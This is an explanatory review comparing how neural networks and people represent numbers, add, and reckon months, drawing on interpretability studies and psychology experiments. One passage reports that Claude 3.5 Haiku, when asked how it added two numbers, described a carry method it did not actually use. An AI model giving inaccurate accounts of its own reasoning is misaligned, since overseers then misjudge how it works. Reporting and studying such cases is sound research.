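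In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) put VGG-16, an image-classification network, through the same procedure. For each set of three pictures, they found the two with the most similar activations in a late layer and counted the third as the network's odd one out. They identified 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's and people's representations had a correlation of 0.55 in a representational similarity analysis.

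The dimensions explain that moderate score. Most of the human ones concerned meaning, while many of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Some dimensions that looked shared were not quite the same. For example, the network's animal dimension gave very low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to some cages and mesh. Heat maps and computer-generated pictures, two common tools for interpreting networks, had suggested that the network's dimensions matched their labels, and only the direct comparison with people revealed the mismatch. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network also picked the same odd one out using different dimensions.

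In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out answers each from GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw pictures. Both models are now several generations old. They summarised each model's answers with 66 dimensions, the same number as in an earlier human analysis. The dimensions predicted 57 per cent of GPT-3.5's new choices and 63 per cent of Gemini's, while the human dimensions predicted 64 per cent of people's. Guessing would give 33 per cent. These percentages measure how well the dimensions summarise each system's own choices, not how often the systems agree.

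Both models and people had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport, and the models' dimensions also corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. But several human dimensions for colour and shape, such as "red" and "tubular", had no counterpart in the models, which had dimensions for narrower categories such as vegetables and headwear. People relied on appearance less than VGG-16 did but more than the language models did.

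Du and colleagues could not examine the activations of these two closed models, so the dimensions they found describe patterns in the models' answers. For two open models, they could compare answers with activations. Similarities inferred from the answers of Qwen2-VL, which handles images and text, correlated at 0.70 with human similarities, while those computed from its activations correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The gap in Qwen2-VL fits the suggestion that learning from human text makes a model's output more human-like than its internals. However, two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the simple distance measure that Du and colleagues used may have missed some of the information in the activations.

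### Images that match only for the model

Similarity scores depend on the items researchers choose, usually ordinary photographs. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how Feather and colleagues (2023) used artificial images to look for disagreement between networks and people. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then optimised an artificial image until it produced matching activations at that layer. The result is a model metamer, an image that the network cannot distinguish from the original because every later layer works only from those activations.

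If a person and the network ignored the same differences between images, the person should recognise the metamer too. Feather and colleagues tested this with more than a dozen vision networks by asking people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People could recognise some of the metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Results were similar for two hearing models, where people chose from a list of 793 words. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image made the metamers easier to recognise than the other remedies did, but people still recognised them less often than the networks did.

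According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), other networks can replace the human judges, because much of what a network is insensitive to is specific to that network. Metamers are therefore evidence against full convergence between models, as well as between models and people. This is compatible with the finding that models and people arrange photographs alike, since two systems can agree on how a dog, a wolf and a car relate to each other and still disagree about what else would count as a dog.

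### From arrangements to steps

Even perfect agreement on every possible image would not show that a person and a network use the same algorithm. They could have exactly the same distances among the dog, the wolf and the car, yet find the odd one out in different ways. The network might compare all three pairs and set aside the item that isn't in the closest pair. The person might class each item as an animal or a vehicle and pick the one that is alone in its class. Both would choose the car, and representational similarity analysis would give a score of 1. The same problem arises in modular addition, where two different algorithms, the clock and the pizza, both start from numbers placed on a circle.

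Comparing systems layer by layer shows the order in which representations appear, but not the operations that turn one into the next. Researchers have to alter the activations to identify those operations. To compare them with the procedures people use, researchers also need tasks such as arithmetic, where psychologists have already worked out some of those procedures.

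## How models and people represent the size of numbers

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people judge which of two numbers is larger. Researchers can now give language models the same task and inspect the models' activations. Any procedure for comparing or adding numbers must first represent them, so number is a natural place to look for an algorithm that models and people share.

### How people judge which number is larger

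Educated adults hardly ever get wrong which of two digits is larger, so the evidence about how they do it comes mainly from how long they take. In Moyer and Landauer's (1967) experiment, *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, which *Zero as a semantic boundary* recounts, adults answered faster and made fewer errors the further apart the digits were. Moyer and Landauer considered whether people judge digits as they judge physical quantities, such as the lengths of two lines. That would explain the result, since a large difference in length is also easier to see than a small one. They also considered whether people count the gap between the digits or remember a fact for every pair, such as "3 is less than 8". Counting would take longer for 1 and 9 than for 1 and 2, which is the opposite of the result, and remembering each pair gives no obvious reason for distance to matter.

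Psychologists call this the distance effect. They also found a size effect, in which people compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9 although the gap is the same, and a ratio effect, in which people answer faster as the ratio between the numbers grows. All three fit Weber's law, which the physiologist Ernst Weber discovered in judgements of physical sensations. The smallest difference ΔS that an observer can reliably detect is a constant share of the quantity S:

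ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can barely tell 12 dots from 10, and needs 120 dots to tell them from 100.

*The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (Dehaene, 2003) describes two kinds of mental scale that would produce this law. The scale may be logarithmic with the same amount of noise everywhere, so that 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. Or it may be linear, with noise that grows in proportion to the number. Both predict essentially the same judgements, so behaviour alone can hardly decide between them. To look for other evidence, Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were comparing sets of dots. Each neuron responded most to one number, such as three, and less to nearby numbers. The neurons' response curves were lopsided and differed in width from number to number when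 plotted on a linear scale, but were symmetrical and equally wide on a logarithmic scale. However, a power function fitted almost as well, and the recordings covered only the numbers 1 to 5. Researchers have since found neurons with similar tuning in people and crows, according to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*.

People may represent written numerals differently from dots. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) summarises Dehaene's triple-code model, in which people represent numbers as digits, as words and as approximate magnitudes on a mental number line, and translate between these codes as a task requires. *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers* cites recordings from neurosurgical patients in which some neurons responded to dots and others to numerals.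 In *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017) argue that the distance effect for numerals comes from how strongly people associate each number with "small" or "large", rather than from a noisy number line. Psychologists still disagree about what causes these well-established effects when the numbers are written.

### Why a limited code might be logarithmic

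Efficient coding, the idea that limited resources shape how brains represent quantities, offers a reason for logarithmic spacing. Suppose a system has 30 distinguishable levels with which to represent the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and meets each number s with a frequency proportional to 1/s, so that 10 turns up ten times as often as 100. The levels carry the most information if the system uses all of them equally often, which means that each level should cover a range of numbers with the same total frequency. The total frequency of the numbers from a to b is proportional to

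∫ (1/s) ds from a to b = log b − log a = log(b/a)

which depends only on the ratio of b to a. The ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 all have a ratio of ten, so each gets ten levels, and the numbers from 1 to 10 take up as much of the scale as those from 100 to 1,000. Each level ends at about 1.26 times the number where it began, because ten such steps multiply to ten. The system can therefore detect differences of about 26 per cent at any size, which is Weber's law.

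The derivation depends on limited capacity as well as the right frequencies. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026), in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, found signs of such a limit in people. Their subjects' imprecision grew with the range of the numbers, but less than proportionally, and the relation differed between estimating a number and comparing two. That fits a trade-off between the reward for accuracy in each task and the resources a precise code requires. It is harder to explain why Nieder and Miller's monkeys had neurons with a compressed scale, since they saw the numbers 1 to 5 about equally often in training and equal use would give equal spacing. Perhaps the scale depends on how often numbers occur over a lifetime, or a species' history, rather than in one experiment.

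Language models learn from text in which small numbers are much more common than large ones, but they don't need to conserve metabolic energy. If they also represent numbers on a logarithmic scale, as people do, the statistics of the data may be enough to explain it.

### Logarithmic scales in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested this with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models read 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity", and also read durations from a second to a year and distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli measured how far apart the activations were in each of the 16 layers in the upper half of each model, then compared this spacing with linear and logarithmic scales.

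The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one in all 96 conditions (two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 layers). In Llama's best layers for numbers, the logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in the distances between activations, and the linear scale explained 14 to 32 per cent. Cacioli also fitted a scale on which a number's position is proportional to its size raised to a power β, where β = 1 is linear and values near zero are practically logarithmic. For numbers, β was about 0.01. The corresponding figure for human perception of brightness is about 0.33, so the models compressed numbers more than people compress brightness.

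The training data only partly explain this. In six million whole numbers from web text, frequency fell with size s in proportion to 1/s^0.77, which is a slower decline than 1/s. Cacioli considers that close enough to 1/s for a roughly logarithmic code. But in the simple derivation above, an exponent of 0.77 would give the range from 100 to 1,000 nearly three times as many levels as the range from 1 to 10, so the models' scale is more compressed than equal use predicts. Word frequency alone doesn't produce the pattern, because nouns with the same frequencies as the numbers didn't show it. Cacioli did not train any model on text with different number frequencies, so the link between the data and the scale is a correlation.

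Representing numbers on a logarithmic scale also did not guarantee that a model could compare quantities. Cacioli asked models questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75 per cent when one quantity was 5 per cent larger to 89 per cent when it was three times as large. This gave a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. But Llama still got about one pair in nine wrong when one quantity was three times the other, a mistake that a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would almost never make.

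Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Even with plain digits, such as 47 and 83, it was right only half the time, because it tended to pick the same answer position whatever the numbers were. Cacioli published the plan for these two models before collecting data, and later added a third, Qwen-2.5-7B. Its Weber fraction was 0.18, but the interval ran from 0.04 to 1.53, which is too wide for the estimate to tell us much.

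Llama and Mistral both performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, although their activations represented each on a logarithmic scale. The questions mixed units (for example, whether a year is longer than 200 days), and the activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not close together, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the sizes. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in a single unit if this problem arose, but did not. A version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions had an equally clear scale for numbers and also scored 50 per cent on comparing them. The scale therefore came from learning to predict text, and any ability to answer questions with it came later.

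Cacioli then pushed the activations along the direction that best tracked the logarithm of a number, and measured how far the probability of each answer moved compared with a push in a random direction. In Llama, the number direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random one in layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was still weak, but only 1.2 times the effect in layer 23, where the pattern was strongest. The layer with the most human-like number line thus had the least measurable influence on the comparison. In Mistral the ratios were 2.9 and 2.3. The effect in Llama's layer 5 was small, at 2.8 percentage points, and Cacioli ran this analysis after a planned test with digits had failed to meet its criterion. Later layers might also use size in a form that a push along one straight line doesn't disturb.

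### Where the number line holds and where it breaks

Hu, Niu and Varma looked for the human effects in four models, from the early BERT to a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics. They took activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order and arithmetic. They used similarity in place of response time, assuming that numbers with similar activations would be slow to compare. The distance and ratio effects appeared across these tasks. The size effect appeared in all of the tasks for BERT but only some for the Qwen2.5 model. These results describe how the activations are arranged, not how the models compare numbers, because the models weren't choosing between two numbers. Digits and number words occupied separate regions with matching arrangements, which loosely resembles Dehaene's separate codes for digits and words.

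Testing models on pictures allows a closer comparison with human experiments, which use dots. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image-and-text models on counting between 1 and 100 objects. The four best models were right for 95 per cent of sets of up to four objects, 86 per cent of sets from 5 to 20, and 52 per cent of larger sets, and they undercounted sets above 50. People also judge the size of sets of up to four objects almost without error and estimate larger ones. But the models' average error rose from 4 per cent of the true number in the middle range to 17 per cent in the top range, whereas Weber's law implies a roughly constant percentage.

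Probes could recover the number of objects from early layers of the vision component in both strong and weak models, and the differences between models arose mainly in the language component. In the language component of the better counters, a logarithmic curve explained on average 95 per cent of the arrangement of the numbers 1 to 100 along the main direction of variation, compared with 43 per cent in the worse counters. Models with a more human-like number line thus tended to count better. But the better models were also mostly newer or larger, and Fu, Li and colleagues did not alter any activations to test whether the number line helped.

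In ordinary text the number line is much less orderly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Mistral-7B explained over 99.8 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of numbers in uniform test sentences, but only 51 per cent in text from scientific papers, where numbers have many different roles. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) grouped numbers from web text by order of magnitude. In three models, the average activations of these groups spread over four or five dimensions with no clear order. They also examined sparse autoencoder features in two of the models, and none of the 20 that varied most between groups rose or fell steadily with number size. Experiments that place every number in the same short sentence may therefore produce a more orderly representation than the model has when it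 reads a news report.

Models space numbers unevenly even when the surrounding sentences are uniform. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that in all six models tested, the activations for 9 and 10, and for 99 and 100, were further apart than they would be on a logarithmic scale. Among numbers from 70 to 130, Llama's best correlation with the logarithmic scale was 0.44, and it rose to 0.68 when the scale included a fixed extra gap at 100. No comparable gap appeared at 15 or 150. Llama encodes both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so the gap between them could reflect the number of written digits but not the number of tokens.

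The written form of numbers affects how people process them too, and their response times also jump at decade boundaries. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* describes an experiment in which people compared 42 with 57 faster than 47 with 62, although both pairs differ by 15. Both digits of 57 are larger than those of 42, but 62 has a smaller final digit than 47. A single number line doesn't predict this difference. *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies* describes a hybrid account in which people process the whole number and its separate digits in parallel.

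### Digits on circles

Language models also represent digits, in a form that research on human number lines doesn't describe. Amit Levy and Mor Geva found that the final digit of a number could be read from a model's activations with high accuracy, and that the activations place digits around a circle. This is a Fourier feature like those in the small networks that learned clock arithmetic. A circle of period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so 7, 17 and 997 share one point, and 9 is next to 10. On a circle of period 2, position shows only whether a number is odd or even. A single circle contains no information about overall size, but several with different periods can together identify an exact number.

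In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from three families and found that all of them initially encode numbers with the same 63 dominant frequencies. Probes built from sine waves identified the exact number with over 90 per cent accuracy in most of the layers and models tested, including when the number appeared in ordinary prose. So although Bassi and Tomar did not find numbers arranged in order along a line in such text, activations can still contain the exact value in another form.

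When models got multiplications and divisions wrong, Štefánik and colleagues also moved the activations towards the sine-wave code for the correct answer. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors, so later layers can use the code. Because the researchers supplied the answer, the experiment doesn't show how a model normally calculates it, although other work has found models that use this kind of code to add.

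People's digit-by-digit comparisons only partly resemble a circular representation of digits. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* attributes them to separate short number lines for tens and units. The digits 0 and 9 are at opposite ends of such a line, but they would be next to each other on a circle. Nothing in the distance, size or ratio effects suggests that people's sense of magnitude starts again every two, five or ten numbers, although people do know which numbers are odd.

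### How both codes can coexist

A list of several thousand activations has room for a line and many circles. Suppose that size varies along one direction and each circle occupies two others, all at right angles. The squared distance between the activations for m and n is then

A × (log m − log n)² + sum over periods T of B × [1 − cos(2π(m − n)/T)]

where A sets the strength of the line, and B, which may differ for each period, the strength of each circle. For 19 and 29, the terms for periods 2, 5 and 10 are zero, so only the difference in size remains. For 19 and 20, the difference in size is tiny and the circles supply nearly all the distance. A researcher who measures similarity over a wide range of numbers may find a line, while another who trains a probe for the last digit finds a circle, and both are right about the same activations.

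Hu, Niu and Varma measured the angles between directions that represent properties of numbers in the mathematical version of Qwen2.5. The direction that separates odd from even numbers was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for size, so a change along one barely affects the other. The direction that separates primes from other numbers was at 68.8 degrees to the direction for size. They attribute the smaller angle to the fact that primes become rarer as numbers get larger.

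The choice of numbers also affects which code an experiment can detect. Cacioli's first study used 17 numbers that were 10 or larger, and the only one that wasn't a multiple of ten was 15. Multiples of ten all fall on the same point of any circle with period 2, 5 or 10, so testing these numbers could reveal very little of the sine-wave code. Cacioli had planned to search for periodic patterns only if the logarithmic and power scales fitted poorly, which never happened. The good logarithmic fit is therefore weak evidence against the circles.

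### Periodic spikes in models and in word counts

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that much of the agreement between models on the sine-wave code requires no understanding of number, although the code is so common that it looks like strong evidence of convergence. They measured how strongly values repeat at each period in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Embeddings are the lists of activations that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Spikes appeared at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models of other designs, and older methods that assign each word a single fixed list of numbers.

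The same spikes appeared in a count, made without any model, of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than nearby numbers, so the counts rise and fall at regular intervals.

A functional code for remainders should not only repeat but also group numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T, so that a simple probe can tell the groups apart. Fu, Zhou and colleagues proved that without a spike at period T, no linear probe can sort numbers by remainder better than chance. But however large the spike is, a probe may still do barely better than chance, because the spike depends only on how far apart the groups' averages are. If the numbers within each group are scattered widely in the same directions, the groups overlap and the probe can't separate them. Similarly, knowing that two crowds differ in average height isn't enough to work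 out which crowd a particular person came from.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained networks of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens. These included a transformer, an LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward), and Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that also carries a memory. The scores below run from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect sorting.

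| System | Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes, with more power at period 10 than the transformer | Chance | Chance |
| Counts of numbers in the text | Yes | Chance | Chance |

A score of 85 for the last digit means that the probe was right about 87 per cent of the time. The LSTM's highest ratio of separation between groups to scatter within them was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. The LSTM's design caused this difference. Making the LSTM smaller made no difference, but adding connections that carry each layer's input past that layer, like those in transformers, let it separate the groups.

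Fu, Zhou and colleagues also changed the training text, which Cacioli had not done. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the transformer's spikes barely changed, but its probe scores fell to chance. Swapping the numbers in one passage for those in another, which broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words, reduced the score for the last digit from 85 to 29. Allowing only one number in each passage reduced it to 45. Number frequencies are enough to produce the spikes, but a network needs to learn from the contexts in which numbers occur to sort them by remainder.

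The periods come from the way people write numbers. Transformers trained only on addition developed codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when they worked in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 when they worked in base 15. Tokenisation also mattered. Networks that added numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, all developed the same code, because each token of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000. When every number fitted into one token, the code varied between training runs. Convergence here depends on the numerals and tokenisers that models share, and people use only the numerals.

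A table of word counts cannot compare or add numbers, yet it contains a pattern that researchers had taken as evidence of how models represent them. A logarithmic number line could likewise come from the statistics of what people write. The evidence for this is less direct, because none of these experiments changed how often small and large numbers appear and then measured the resulting scale. Some of the human evidence has the same weakness. *Reduced choice-confidence in negative numerals* found that logarithmic distance fitted people's responses better than linear distance, but could not separate the effect of a mental number line from that of familiarity with common numbers. In models, researchers can test whether the line affects the answer, and in Llama it had the least effect in the layers where it was clearest. An auditor who found such a line in a late layer would therefore have little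 reason to conclude that the model had compared two numbers by their positions on it.

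## How models and people add, count and reckon months

Researchers have traced in detail how models add numbers and answer questions about the calendar, by altering the models' activations as they work. Psychologists have studied how people do both.

### How people add

Most adults seem to recall the sums of single digits, while children often count. Barrouillet and Thevenot dispute that adults recall very small sums. People of every age take longer and make more mistakes when the numbers are larger. This may be because they practise small sums more, or because they use slower methods more often for large ones.

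Hardly anyone has memorised 36 + 59. The usual school method starts with the ones column, where 6 + 9 makes 15, so the pupil writes 5, carries 1 and adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9 tens. The ones have to be added first because the carry affects the tens. Many people doing the sum in their heads instead add 36 and 60 and take away 1, or add 80 and 15.

One person may use several of these methods. In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Siegler gave young children addition problems and asked after each one how they had solved it. Individual children switched between recalling, guessing, counting from one and counting up from the larger number. Their average response times fitted that last method well, although they reported using it on only about a third of the problems.

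### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 without writing out its working. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, in which 30 million features stand in for its neurons, and traced how each feature influenced later ones. The substitute is imperfect, so they treat a trace as a hypothesis and test it by altering features in the original model. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

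The trace for 36 + 59 shows two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within about five of the true sum is enough to identify it. Here, the estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85.

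The last-digit path resembles human recall, and Lindsey and colleagues compare it to the table of one-digit sums that many people memorise. The rough path looks more like estimation. But nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying. The rough path works with each number as a whole, so its estimate already includes the extra ten without needing the result of the last-digit path.

This difference should affect the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry answers 85, which is ten too low, and can make this mistake only on sums that need a carry. A model whose rough estimate is too far off could answer either 85 or 105, and could make similar mistakes on sums without a carry. Researchers could look for this pattern using only the model's answers.

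The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one example, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the publication year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This shows that the model uses the same feature to work out last digits in very different settings.

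The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two parallel paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that didn't give it access to its own method. The reply describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, so an overseer who read only the reply would wrongly conclude that the model uses the method taught in school.

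### Rotation or a bag of rules

Researchers have described addition in smaller open models in two apparently incompatible ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use the clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. In the three models they studied, the numbers from 0 to 99 lie on a helix that combines a straight line for size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. On this account, a model adds 36 and 59 on each circle separately:

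period 10: 216° + 324° = 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5

period 100: 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, which is the position of 95

The circle of period 100 gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10 and 180 degrees apart on the circle of period 2, so these smaller circles make up for the imprecision of the large one. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules, which represent numbers as lengths.

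Researchers tested whether GPT-J, a 2021 model, uses the helix by giving it a sum with one number changed, then restoring the activations for the original number. At the layer where it worked best, restoring only the nine values that describe the helix had 86 per cent of the largest effect of restoring all the activations. Attention copies both numbers to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

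However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that turns two helices into one. They have good evidence for what the model represents before and after the supposed rotation, but they only infer the rotation. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. They accept that the clock may be one of several methods.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models and two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They plotted how each important neuron responds to different pairs of numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and another because the first number is even. Each neuron makes some answers slightly more likely or passes information to later layers, and together they favour 158.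 The researchers call this collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

In Llama-3-8B, an automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several rules supporting each answer. Nikankin and colleagues had defined the types of rule by looking for patterns they could recognise, and they warn that the model may use different categories.

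The two accounts partly describe the same neurons in different terms. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is active once every ten numbers, which corresponds to one position on a circle of period 10. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 corresponds to a stretch of the number line or an arc of a large circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features for addition but consider them only part of the mechanism.

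The disagreement is about how the neurons work together. If models rotate, the neurons for each circle should combine to point to the right position for any pair of numbers. If the neurons are a loose collection of rules, some problems may have too few rules to support the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than those it got right, but the neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly. So missing rules don't explain the errors, but this result doesn't show that models rotate either.

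Both studies used models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. The school method needs separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time may add differently from these.

### Six months after August in Llama

Questions about months allow a sharper comparison, because there are several simple ways to answer them and each predicts different difficulties.

| Procedure | Six months after August | What should make a question harder |
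|---|---|---|
| Recite the months | September, October, November, December, January, February | A longer interval, or going backwards |
| Add and convert | 8 + 6 = 14, which corresponds to February | Passing the end of the year |
| Rotate around a circle of months | 240° + 180° = 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is February | Neither, since a circle has no first month |

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the months on a circle, which suggests that they calculate with months by rotating around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild* and found that the model instead adds and then converts the sum to a month.

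They first located the step that combines the month with the interval. For each piece of information, such as the starting month, they searched the activations for a small set of directions that carried it. They then copied only those directions from one question to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the second step of layer 18, copying the starting month had the predicted effect 93 per cent of the time. Just after that step, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could change the answer directly. This suggests that the model combines the month and the interval in that step.

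The circle of months was present at the word "August", but the model combines its inputs at the last token of the question. At that token, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs.

To find out what layer 18 produces, Feucht and colleagues copied its output between calendar questions and ordinary sums. When they copied from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14. Copying from calendar questions into sums produced the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases and never produced a month. It also gave different numbers for questions whose sums were 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. If the model had already converted the sum to a position in the 12-month cycle, both questions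 would have given the same number.

Those successes include cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. The circles that the researchers found for sums have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 14 and 114 have the same position on each of them. None has a period of 12, so the model calculates with circles suited to decimal numbers.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, perform most of this calculation. Calculations with months, weekdays and hours all use neurons from this set, as do ordinary sums. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the same step of the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. One neuron responds in the same way to seven months after June and seven hours after 06:00.

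These neurons also help settle the dispute about rotation. Individually, they look like rules. For calendar questions, one neuron multiplies two signals, one for a starting number divisible by five and the other for an interval that leaves remainder 1. But the neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum on that period's circle. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only those two made the model more likely to answer with a neighbouring month. So for addition in this model, the rules are parts of a coordinated method. Feucht and colleagues did not study subtraction, multiplication or division, which Nikankin and colleagues also examined.

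The model's errors are also consistent with adding first and then converting the sum to a month. It was right every time the answer fell in the same year, even for eleven months after January. When the answer fell in a later year, its accuracy dropped to 55 per cent. It made mistakes even on short intervals such as two months after December, which are easy for someone reciting the months in order. Sometimes the sum was correct but the conversion failed. The model got "twenty months after October" wrong, but its activations could still produce 30, the correct sum of 10 and 20, when the researchers copied them into an addition problem.

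Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 into February. It does not seem to be applying a general method for remainders, because it did worse when they asked it for the remainder of a sum after division by 12. The weekday results are also puzzling, because the model seemed to number Monday as 5 in one experiment, but in another the best results came from counting Saturday as 0. The findings cover only one model and questions that go forward in time.

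### English and Chinese months

English speakers usually count months by reciting their names in order. In the 1980s, William Friedman found that they took longer over longer intervals and when going backwards, and that speaking tasks interfered with their answers. Chinese speakers can use arithmetic instead, which is easier, because their month names are numbers. January is literally "one month" and June is "six month", so a Chinese speaker can find the month five months after January by adding five to one.

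In *The linguistic transparency of first language calendar terms affects calendar calculations*, Bassetti, Clarke and Trenkic (2018) gave 18 English speakers and 18 Chinese speakers who had learned English the same questions in English. They said that a flower takes seven months to blossom, then asked when it would blossom or when someone had planted it. When working out when it would blossom, 80 per cent of the English speakers reported reciting the months, and all the bilinguals reported calculating. One bilingual described adding 7 to 11 for November, getting 18, and subtracting 12 to reach June. Llama's sum and conversion follow the same steps in the same order.

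Such reports could be wrong, as Claude's was, but the response times broadly support them. The table gives the averages in seconds.

| Question | English speakers | Chinese–English bilinguals |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, same year | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Forward, into the next year | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Backward, same year | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Backward, into the previous year | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The English speakers took almost twice as long to go backwards as forwards, as expected if they were reciting a list. The bilinguals did not, but they slowed down when a backward question crossed into the previous year and required another calculation. Crossing into the next year made no reliable difference to either group on forward questions about months. For weekdays, crossing the end of the week slowed the bilinguals but not the English speakers.

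The difference seems to come from the names, not from Chinese education or culture. Bassetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang with Chinese adults who used two calendars equally often. Those asked about the solar calendar, which has numbered months, calculated, while those asked about the traditional lunar calendar, whose units have names such as "heavy snow", recited.

Speakers of each language vary in the method they use, however. When going backwards through the months, 40 per cent of the English speakers used numbers at least some of the time, and a fifth of the bilinguals recited the months in Chinese. In other experiments, English speakers also took longer to answer questions that cross the end of the year.

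### Which people the model resembles

Llama answered questions in English, but its main steps match those of most Chinese speakers, not most English speakers. Whether its method is "human-like" therefore depends on which people it is compared with. A researcher who tested only one of these groups could conclude that the model uses an alien method, or that it had converged on the human one.

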